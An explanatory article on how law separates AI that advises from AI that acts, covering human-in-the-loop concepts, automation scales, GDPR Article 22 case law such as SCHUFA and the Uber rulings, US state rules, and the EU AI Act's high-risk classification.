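# The regulatory line between AI that advises and AI that acts

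## Advice, decision and action: what the terms mean and what depends on them

Many laws distinguish between software that advises a person and software that acts by itself. The distinction appears in data protection law, the European Union's AI Act, the rules for medical software, financial regulation and military policy on autonomous weapons. It can determine whether a company needs a regulator's clearance before it sells a product, or whether a citizen can insist that a person review her case. The wording and the test differ between bodies of rules, but they share the idea that a machine produces an output, which either goes to a person first or takes effect directly.

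Suppose that a welfare office has a statistical model that scores benefit claims by how likely it is that the claimant has no entitlement. The office could build the model into its work in four ways:

- **(a) Score.** The model's score appears on an official's screen beside the claim. The official reads the file, decides, and writes to the claimant.
- **(b) Draft.** The software writes a letter of refusal, which goes out when the official signs it with a click.
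- **(c) Countdown.** The software writes the letter and sends it after an hour unless the official objects.
- **(d) Automatic.** The software writes the letter and sends it.

The same model, with the same data and error rate, can be used in all four cases. Only the arrangement around it changes, so the power of the software is a poor guide to which side of the line it falls on. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) makes this point about cars, noting that the highest level on the motor industry's scale of automation describes what a vehicle can do in all conditions, whether or not it carries someone who could take the wheel. The software can also be simple. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices the EU institutions' own use of personal data, covers systems that run on fixed rules as well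 as those that use AI.

Both ends of the range exist. In 2017, according to the EDPS, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. This was the score arrangement, since officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation. Michigan's unemployment agency used something close to the automatic arrangement. Its system, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked. If no answer came, it charged them and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues recount that it did all this without any human involvement.

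### In, on and out of the loop

*Decision support* is software whose output goes to a person whose job is to decide what to do with it. *Autonomous execution* is software whose output takes effect without a person approving that case. The score and the draft are decision support. The countdown and the automatic letter are autonomous execution, even though an official watches over one of them.

A second set of terms describes that official's role. With a *human in the loop*, nothing happens in a case until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody is watching in time to stop it. The first two might use almost identical screens, with the same letter and a button beneath it, but they differ in what happens if the official does nothing. If the official goes home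 sick, the letters under the draft arrangement stay unsigned and claimants lose nothing yet except time, whereas under the countdown every letter goes out.

Writers do not all use the terms this way. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, as summarised in Lazcoz and de Hert's *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (2022), comes close to this usage. Its example of a human in the loop is a refusal of social security benefits, which only a person may issue, and its example of a human on the loop is a driverless car with a stop button. Lazcoz and de Hert use "out of the loop" even where a person can review the decision afterwards, as with a refused credit card application. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds the human in command, who decides what the system does in general but takes no part in individual cases. The head of the welfare office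 who picks one of the four arrangements is in that position.

Crootof and colleagues use a much broader definition. They count as "in the loop" anyone who can intervene in an individual decision, including the official with an hour to object and people who have no real chance of changing the result. Other scholars, and two of the three co-authors in earlier work, would exclude people who merely rubber-stamp decisions. Crootof and colleagues chose the broad definition because they wanted to survey the law as it stands, and the law often puts people into these systems without making sure that they can do the job.

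Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. In an example Crootof and colleagues borrow, an elevator is fully automatic if the task is moving a cabin between floors, but has a human in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, the welfare official who signs drafts is in the loop if the task is refusing claims. But if the task is picking out which claims deserve suspicion, the software does it alone in all four versions, and the official sees only the results.

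### Two scales of automation

Engineers had to describe such arrangements long before lawyers did. The best-known scale comes from a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, whose subject was how to divide the work between a human operator and a computer. It has ten levels, which run roughly as follows:

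1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
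7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and determines whether to report.

The draft sits at level 5 and the countdown at level 6. The automatic letter is at level 7 if the office receives a notice of each refusal, and higher if it does not. Decision support turns into autonomous execution between levels 5 and 6. The step is small on paper, but its size in practice depends on what counts as plenty of time. An hour is ample for a single letter, but if 500 letters arrive together, it leaves about seven seconds for each. When Sheridan and two colleagues restated the scale in 2000, level 6 gave the person only a *restricted* time for a veto, which may describe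 more real systems.

The score is harder to place on the scale. A number alone lists no options and recommends nothing, so level 1 is the nearest fit, although the software may have done most of the analysis. If the office tells its staff that a score above 80 normally means refusal, the same number becomes a suggestion, at level 3. This is because the scale has a single dimension, on which more automation always means less human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

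The restatement formed part of a model meant to deal with this, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each function can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, independently of the others. The ten levels mostly describe the third function, selecting a decision. Applied to the benefit claim, the two schemes give this:

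| | (a) Score | (b) Draft | (c) Countdown | (d) Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level on the 1978 scale | 1, or 3 with a cut-off score | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
| Gathering information | Mostly software | Software | Software | Software |
| Analysing it | Mostly software | Software | Software | Software |
| Selecting a decision | Official | Software proposes, official approves | Software, unless the official objects | Software |
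| Carrying it out | Official | Software, after a click | Software, after an hour | Software |
| Position of the person | In the loop | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |

The system in the score column is highly automated in analysis but not at all in execution. The model may have compared a claim with a million others, but a person still has to write the letter. An engineer could fairly call this system advanced automation even though a lawyer would call it advice.

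In the draft column, the software does almost all the work of execution. It composes, addresses and sends the letter, and the official only has to click once. The official has the same authority as in the score version, because no refusal goes out without their consent. The four functions describe who does the work, but the legal line, in most of its forms, depends on who has to approve the decision. Software can therefore take over nearly all the work without changing who holds the authority, at least on paper.

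Authority over the last step also covers only part of the decision. The EDPS observes that the system has already determined which data matter and what to infer from them before a recommendation reaches the screen. An official might see a score of 87, for example, but not the mismatched payslip behind it. Psychologists have also documented *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of weighing the other available evidence.

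### A line that triggers a rule, and a duty to keep a person involved

Lawmakers sometimes use human involvement to decide whether a rule applies. In other cases, the rule applies regardless, and human involvement is one of its requirements.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It clearly covers the automatic letter. If an official really decides, the article does not apply, though the rest of the regulation does. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 makes a similar distinction for medical software. As Crootof and colleagues explain, a program that supports a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations is likely to fall outside the definition of a medical device, which spares its developer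 a slow and costly approval process. The Duke University team that built Sepsis Watch, an alert system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, worked with regulatory officials to make sure that it qualified as decision support.

Some laws instead make human involvement a duty. The law firm DLA Piper notes that human oversight is one of the EU AI Act's central requirements for high-risk systems. Having an official oversee such a system helps the office meet this requirement but does not exempt the system from it. Similarly, when a public agency in Colorado uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects, trained people with authority to alter those decisions must review them.

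Lazcoz and de Hert distinguish two roles for people in Article 22 of the GDPR. In the first, a person takes part in the decision, which keeps it from being solely automated. In the second, a person serves as a safeguard when the GDPR permits a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or the individual has consented. The individual can then demand that a person step in, and can contest the result. Because this second person steps in only on request, they may never see most cases.

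The difference between treating human involvement as a trigger and treating it as a duty matters most when the involvement is poor. Suppose the official signs every draft unread. If human involvement is a trigger, either the signature counts and the office escapes the rule, or it doesn't count and the office has been breaking the whole rule since it installed the software. If it is a duty, the rule applied all along and the office has failed to meet one of several obligations. A trigger therefore gives organisations a reason to add a person, but no reason to ensure that person does the job well unless the test depends on what they do. Crootof and colleagues call this regulatory arbitrage.

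Duties are also easier to adjust than a trigger, which either applies or does not. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) calls for formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low. But a law can require oversight and set few standards for its quality. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds both European laws inadequate in this respect.

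### Why the law might go easier on advice

Lawmakers seldom specify what they want the person to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, from protecting the dignity of those affected to preserving jobs. Three of these roles are most relevant to why advice might deserve lighter rules than action.

A person can catch errors. Some are plain mistakes. The official in the benefit office, for example, might know that a claimant's income record belongs to someone else with the same name. Other errors arise because a sound general estimate does not fit the case, as when software assumes that a blood transfusion is an option for a patient whose religion forbids it. A later audit of the Michigan system found that 93 per cent of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, against 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the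 gap is only a rough measure of what the reviewers added, and 44 per cent is still a high error rate. After a class action, the state nonetheless agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

A person is also accountable for the result. A claimant refused by an official can ask that official for reasons, complain about her, or name her in an appeal. Lawmakers may see less need to regulate an adviser if the professional receiving the advice already owes duties of care and can lose her licence. Crootof and colleagues think it is legitimate to hold the person responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

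Having a person act on the model's advice also limits how fast errors spread. An official who spends ten minutes on each claim can refuse at most about 45 people in a working day, so a fault in the model can cause only about that many wrongful refusals by her before the next morning. The automatic version could send the same mistaken letter to every claimant in the country overnight. Crootof and colleagues call this slowing effect the friction role, and suggest that a regulator worried about high-frequency trading could use it deliberately by requiring a person to approve each trade.

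## Decisions made solely by a machine: data protection law

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the limit on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which binds an organisation even if no one complains. The article words this limit as a right, which suggests that a person has to claim it.

A bank that lets software refuse loans by itself therefore needs an exception, and the article provides three. The first two are contractual necessity and explicit consent, and under either one the applicant can have a human review the decision. The third applies when EU or national law authorises the decision and includes its own safeguards.

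### The three conditions

The prohibition applies only if there is a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects.

The regulation does not define *decision*. The CJEU reads the word broadly, partly because the regulation's preamble says a decision may include a "measure". The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

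In its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection regulators, gives speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of *solely automated* processing. Issuing such fines need not involve *profiling*, the GDPR's term for automated processing that evaluates a person, for instance by predicting her reliability.

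The Working Party lists cancelling a contract, denying a statutory benefit and refusing someone entry to a country as *legal effects*. *Similarly significant* effects can include the loss of credit, health care, a job or a university place. Most targeted advertising falls below this threshold, but the Working Party thinks repeated adverts for expensive loans could reach it if they target someone in financial difficulty.

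A refused benefit claim clearly has a legal effect, so for the welfare office everything depends on the word "solely".

### What a reviewer has to do

The Working Party stated in its guidelines, which it revised in February 2018, that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated, even though a literal reading of "solely" would let an organisation escape the article by having someone click a button.

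To count as human involvement, oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, the organisation should also record how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

Suppose the welfare official signs refusal letters that the software has drafted. She may have the authority to withhold her signature, and she may know the benefit rules well. But if her screen shows only the letter, she cannot consider the relevant data. Under the Working Party's test, the office is then making solely automated decisions, even though she approves every letter. Having a human in the loop is therefore not enough to take a decision outside Article 22.

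The guidelines are less clear about a diligent reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software. One of their examples puts a recommendation outside the article if a person reviews it and "takes account of other factors" in making the final decision, which describes what the reviewer does. The phrase "actual influence on the result" could instead refer to what she changes, and a careful reviewer of an accurate system would change very little. The more sensible reading is that she must be able to change the result and must review the case closely enough to see when she should. The guidelines set no minimum time per case or minimum rate of disagreement.

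The timing of human review also matters. In an example about online loans, the Working Party treats a decision as solely automated if it goes out without "prior and meaningful assessment by a human". If a letter goes out automatically after an hour unless the official objects, the decision would count as solely automated whenever she spent that hour on something else.

### SCHUFA: a score that is already a decision

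The guidelines mostly assume that a single organisation has both the software and the reviewer, but the CJEU's leading case involved two organisations, each of which could say that the other had made the decision.

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders and other businesses with credit scores. It compares a person with others who have similar characteristics and calculates how likely that person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

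OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

In December 2023 the CJEU held that it could. It took the three conditions in turn:

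1. The concept of a decision is wide enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produced the score by automated profiling, which nobody disputed.
3. The score affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The result depended largely on the second step. Once the score counts as the decision, "solely" concerns how SCHUFA made the score, and nobody at SCHUFA weighed up OQ's case. The bank employee's actions matter only at the third step, as evidence of how much weight the score carries. The CJEU could therefore apply Article 22 without finding that anyone at the bank had rubber-stamped the score.

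Its main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision. At most, she could demand it from the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. The agency would also escape the prohibition and its safeguards, even though its score had largely determined the outcome.

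The ruling meant that SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions to continue its credit scoring. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a section of German data protection law on scoring could provide one. It doubted that the section was adequate, since it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left the question to the German court, while noting that SCHUFA would breach the prohibition if the section was incompatible with EU law. The EU AI Act separately regulates credit scoring as a high-risk use.

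### What "draws strongly" leaves open

The judgment does not specify how much reliance on the score is enough. It refers to a lender that draws "strongly" on the score, a score that plays a "determining role", and refusal "in almost all cases". A bank that refuses 99 per cent of applicants with poor scores meets all three descriptions, but one that refuses 70 per cent might meet the first and not the last.

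As an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. It did not examine how banks work itself. Another court with different evidence about a different lender could reach the opposite result about the same score. This is awkward for a credit agency, because whether it makes decisions depends on what its customers do with the score after receiving it.

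A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. Bank staff might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because they never look further, or because they read each file and find that the score was right. The judgment does not distinguish between these explanations, and for its purposes it may not have to, since the applicant needs to know how the agency calculated her score in both cases.

It is less clear whether the reasoning extends to an organisation that produces its own scores. The CJEU stressed that its case involved three parties. A welfare office that builds its own model holds all the information about it, so a claimant does not face the same gap between agency and lender. But the office could still evade Article 22 if its staff follow the score almost every time. The Working Party's test for token involvement seems a more direct way to address that risk.

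### Uber and Ola: what the reviewers did

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took that more direct route in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, when it decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

On paper, Uber's procedure included serious human review. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output. WageIndicator's *March 2021* note on the earlier proceedings says the two had to agree. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported that in 2021 the lower court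 had accepted this as enough human intervention.

The appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. Uber said that its team in Kraków had investigated each case manually, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* note, the company did not show that this was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

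The court reached the opposite conclusion about the fourth driver. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a summary from an EU agency, describes the reviews as "only a symbolic act". Fuller accounts support only the narrower conclusion that Uber failed to prove they were anything more. Even on that narrower reading, a company cannot establish that review took place just by showing a written protocol and naming two reviewers. An interview is better evidence, since it can bring in facts that the software never had. It is still imperfect evidence, because a reviewer can ignore the driver's answers, and can also study the trip records carefully without holding an interview.

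The finding also determined what the drivers could learn. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Drivers who had faced such decisions could obtain the factors involved and their relative weight in general terms, and trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. The driver whom Uber had interviewed could not obtain this information. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. He prefers the view of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation although the decision was not fully automated.

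The systems in the Ola case were further removed from a visible decision. TaxiPoint reported that the court ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" it used to allocate work. As in the SCHUFA case, the rules on automated decisions could apply to an internal score even though it was only one step towards an outcome.

In a later and much larger case against Uber, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €825 million in August 2026 over its practices between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports the authority's findings that software automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have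 reviewed these decisions first.

Uber is appealing. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. It also denies the finding about permanent removal for low ratings. Human review before permanent closure would not resolve the complaint about the suspensions. The authority treated a suspension as a decision in its own right because a suspended driver earns nothing from the platform while she waits.

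### Newer laws define the reviewer's part

The GDPR left regulators and courts to work out what "solely" means. More recent laws include at least part of the answer in their definitions.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Under the new provision, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not list what a reviewer must do, but ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement. In guidance that predates the Act, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asks reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available data and take other factors into account.

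The Act made the definition of automation more explicit and relaxed the rules for decisions that meet it. Except where sensitive data are involved, a British organisation generally no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make such a decision. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

California's regulations on automated decision-making apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The second phrase sounds like a matter of degree, but the regulations define it as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. They then require three things of the human:

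- to know how to interpret and use the output;
- to review and analyse it, along with any other relevant information;
- to have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If an employee does all this, the technology falls outside the definition, however heavily she relies on it. An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. From January 2027, businesses that use covered technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, must give notice and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

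Rules that Colorado adopted in 2023 under its privacy statute create a separate category for superficial review. Processing is "human involved" if a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has authority to change the result. A business may then decline a request to opt out, as long as it explains why. If a person looks at the output without that degree of engagement, the processing is "human reviewed", and the business must honour the request as it would for a fully automated system.

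The state's AI Act of 2024 moved away from a test based on human review. As first passed, it covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning that the system's output assisted in the decision and could alter it. Careful human review would not exempt a system that met this definition. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, which gave it another session to revise the law, so the 2024 wording may not reflect what businesses now have to do.

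The tests give different results for a bank employee who signs recommendations without reading them and one who receives the same recommendations but reads each file and usually agrees.

| Test | Signs unread | Reads and usually agrees |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, on the Working Party's guidance | Solely automated | Not solely automated, though an outside agency's score may be |
| UK Act of 2025 | Solely automated | Not solely automated |
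| California regulations | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado privacy rules of 2023 | Must honour an opt-out | May decline an opt-out |
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Covered | Covered |

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. The proposal would reword the right as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Working Party had taken the stricter view that automation is not necessary if an equally effective and less intrusive method exists. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would not change which decisions count as solely automated, but it would make those decisions easier to justify. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to it.

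### A lender with a cut-off

Much of this assumes that a reviewer sees each case, even if only briefly. But a lender's software might score all 1,000 applications it receives in a month and refuse the 300 applicants who score below 600. Staff then read the other 700 files carefully, lend to 500 people and refuse 200.

No person considered any of the 300 applications below the cut-off, so those refusals are solely automated decisions. They closely match the GDPR's example of an online credit application. The lender could truthfully report that a person had reviewed 70 per cent of applications and every loan it made, but this does not change the status of the refusals, because Article 22 protects individuals.

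The lender's managers chose the cut-off, but they did so without considering any particular applicant, so the decision on each application is still solely automated. The Working Party likewise counts a speed camera's fine as automated, even though someone chose the speed that triggers it. If setting the rule were enough to make a decision human, hardly any system would be solely automated, because people set the rules for nearly all of them.

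The lender might also describe the cut-off as a preliminary sift. The Working Party accepts that automatic sifting may be necessary to produce a shortlist when an employer has tens of thousands of applicants for one job, but it still treats the sift as an automated decision that needs an exception. The lender would struggle to claim the same exception, because reading the remaining 300 applications at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours a month, less than half the time its staff already spend on the others.

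The 300 refusals would still be solely automated decisions if an employee clicked through and approved them as a matter of routine. Letting refused applicants ask for a review would be a safeguard, but the original decisions would still be automated. To take these cases outside Article 22, the lender would have to give the files to someone who could approve a loan despite a low score and who looked for reasons to do so.

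For the 700 applicants above the cut-off, the score is closer to advice. Staff refused 200 of them after reading their files, so a good score did not guarantee approval. If an outside agency supplied the scores, the SCHUFA reasoning would apply most clearly to the 300 applicants below the cut-off, since every insufficient score led to a refusal. The agency would not know which scores were insufficient unless the lender had told it the cut-off.

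The 300 refusals would also count as solely automated under the UK Act, but the lender could generally make them without relying on an exception if it provided the safeguards. They would fit California's definition too, although the state's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, which would include much of a lender's data. Colorado's 2024 wording would have treated all 1,000 applications alike, because the score could alter the outcome of each.

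The example also shows a weakness in one obvious check on human review. A regulator might ask how often the lender's staff overrule the software. That rate could be high for the 700 files they read, but it would not cover the 300 people whom nobody had a chance to approve.

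## Material influence on a decision: the EU AI Act

A lender can take its loan refusals outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the actual decision on each file. This does not change the status of the lender's software under the EU AI Act, because the Act's main rules depend on what the software is for and whether it influences decisions. Those rules require human oversight however the decision is made.

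These rules apply to *high-risk AI systems*. The *provider*, which develops and supplies such a system, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The *deployer*, which uses the system, has fewer duties. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

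### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act has two routes into this category. Article 6(1) covers safety components of certain regulated products, such as AI in a surgical robot. Article 6(2) covers systems meant for a use that appears in Annex III, a list with eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
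- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The Act lists only specific uses within each area. Under essential services, for example, it lists judging whether someone qualifies for public benefits and scoring an individual's creditworthiness. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, so the classification cannot depend on how carefully a particular office later reviews the system's recommendations.

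The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most detailed account of these rules. According to the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under Article 6(2), because adding a person does not change the system's purpose. A model that a welfare office uses to judge claims is on the Annex III list whether it shows an official a score, drafts a letter for the official to sign, or sends the letter itself.

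Providers cannot avoid the high-risk list by keeping a system's purpose vague. If a company presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the assistant as intended for those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help a company whose sales examples show the assistant shortlisting job applicants. A deployer that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties.

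The software must also be an AI system, which the Act defines partly by its capacity to infer how to produce an output. Much software that only applies rules written by people falls outside this definition, although its decisions can still count as solely automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier think that SCHUFA's credit score is unlikely to qualify as AI.

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version would not be binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

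### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, a system has no *material influence* if it does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

Under the recital, whether influence is material depends mainly on the kind of effect the software has, rather than the degree. Converting a scanned letter into text changes the form of a file, whereas assessing the letter's credibility affects the substance of the decision. Influence can be material even if the software does not determine the result and officials follow its output in only a minority of cases. This is a lower bar than the "determining role" that the CJEU described in SCHUFA.

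To use the exemption, a provider must show that its system meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission says there is no separate test of risk beyond these conditions, but it reads them narrowly and in the light of material influence. Its examples include the following:

| Condition | Could be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
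| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Looking for unusual hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| Preparatory task | Pointing an official to the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a specific case |

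**Narrow procedural tasks.** Software that scans the 40 attachments to a visa application, converts them to text and files them under headings such as "travel itinerary" could be exempt. It could not be exempt if it labelled a bank statement "useful" and a letter from the applicant's sister "less useful", even if it recommended nothing about the visa. The official could still open every document, but the labels would give her a reason to skip the letter. The software would also lose the exemption if it hid documents, suggested next steps or assessed credibility.

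The Commission therefore treats steering an official's attention as a form of influence. This partly addresses the EDPS's concern about what a system settles before it recommends anything. How the rule applies to search tools is less clear. Recital 53 lists searching as a preparatory task, but many search tools rank results by relevance, and an official may read only the first few. In the draft, the Commission objects to ranking "in a manner that evaluates" documents. A tool that matches a name or a date would presumably be acceptable, but one that predicts which documents matter to the case probably would not.

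The Commission also gives the example of software that spots incomplete forms and begins the process of returning them to the applicant. This software could be exempt too, even though it starts an action and the labelling software only advises. The Act can therefore be stricter about advice than about action when the advice bears on the merits of a case and the action is clerical.

**Improving completed work.** A person must have finished the work and reached a result before the software is used on it. The Commission points out that lawmakers wrote "improve", not "review". The software may refine or verify the result, but its improvements should not change the rights or economic position of the people affected.

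Flagging a contradiction fits this description less easily than the draft suggests. An official who learns that her refusal letter contradicts the file might grant the benefit after all, which would certainly change the claimant's position. The distinction seems to be that the software identifies a fault and leaves the official to work out the answer, whereas a system that proposes a different solution supplies the answer itself.

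**Detecting patterns.** This condition allows software the most substantial role. Recital 53 gives the example of a tool that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. A welfare office could use a similar tool to discover that one official had refused a claim much like those her colleagues had granted. The Commission sets three limits:

1. The official must have completed her assessment.
2. The software may compare it with earlier decisions, but may not derive criteria from them and propose a new assessment.
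3. The software must not be meant to replace or influence the official's assessment without "proper human review".

A proper review is meaningful and comprehensive, which means the reviewer considers the software's finding together with the elements that went into the original assessment. The software must flag the discrepancy and give information about it. The quality of human review therefore helps to determine whether the exemption applies, but the provider has to judge this before the system is in use. The provider can design the tool for careful review and describe that review in the instructions, but cannot know whether an office will carry it out.

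Preparatory tasks come before the assessment itself, and whether a task qualifies depends on how close it is to the final decision. A tool that shows a benefits official the relevant legislation gives her general information. If it added that this claimant failed the residence test, it would be evaluating the case. The Commission considers that a specific recommendation or evaluation plays "a decisive role" and so cannot be preparatory. It makes no exception for officials who often disagree with the recommendation.

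Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that it only improves finished work. For example, if the instructions for a proofreading tool required an official to read the whole file and reach her own view before using it, they would support the claim that the tool only improves finished work. Requiring an official to approve every recommendation would not support that claim in the same way, because the software would still be making recommendations.

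### Why a score about a person does not qualify

A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so a system profiles people if it uses personal data to evaluate them.

The welfare office's score almost certainly meets this definition, since it uses a claimant's data to predict whether she is entitled to a benefit. It would be high-risk even if every official ignored it. The same is true of software that ranks job applicants or predicts whether they will do well. How much the output influences the decision doesn't matter in these cases, so the exemption is mainly useful for tools that handle documents or supply general information.

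The person profiled need not be the person awaiting the decision. In the Commission's recruitment example, the software would lose the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters. A customs system that uses container numbers, routes and payment methods to predict whether goods break import rules does not profile anyone, because it evaluates consignments. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling either, if the purpose is not to draw conclusions about them.

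### Linked components and self-assessment

A supplier might try to keep each part of a system below the threshold by selling one module that extracts income figures from payslips, another that compares them with tax records, and a third that drafts the decision. The first might count as a narrow procedural task by itself. But the European Commission would assess the modules as a single system if their joint output materially influenced individual decisions.

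The same principle applies to *AI agents*, which pursue a task over several steps using tools such as email or a database. If their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, no agent qualifies for the exemption just because its own step was minor. A component can still qualify if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence the examination of a case. Read strictly, this condition would deny the exemption even to a simple text scanner if a scoring model relied on its output.

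Providers assess for themselves whether a system is exempt, and no authority has to approve the result in advance. The provider must record the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which condition exempts it, and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, order corrections, and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

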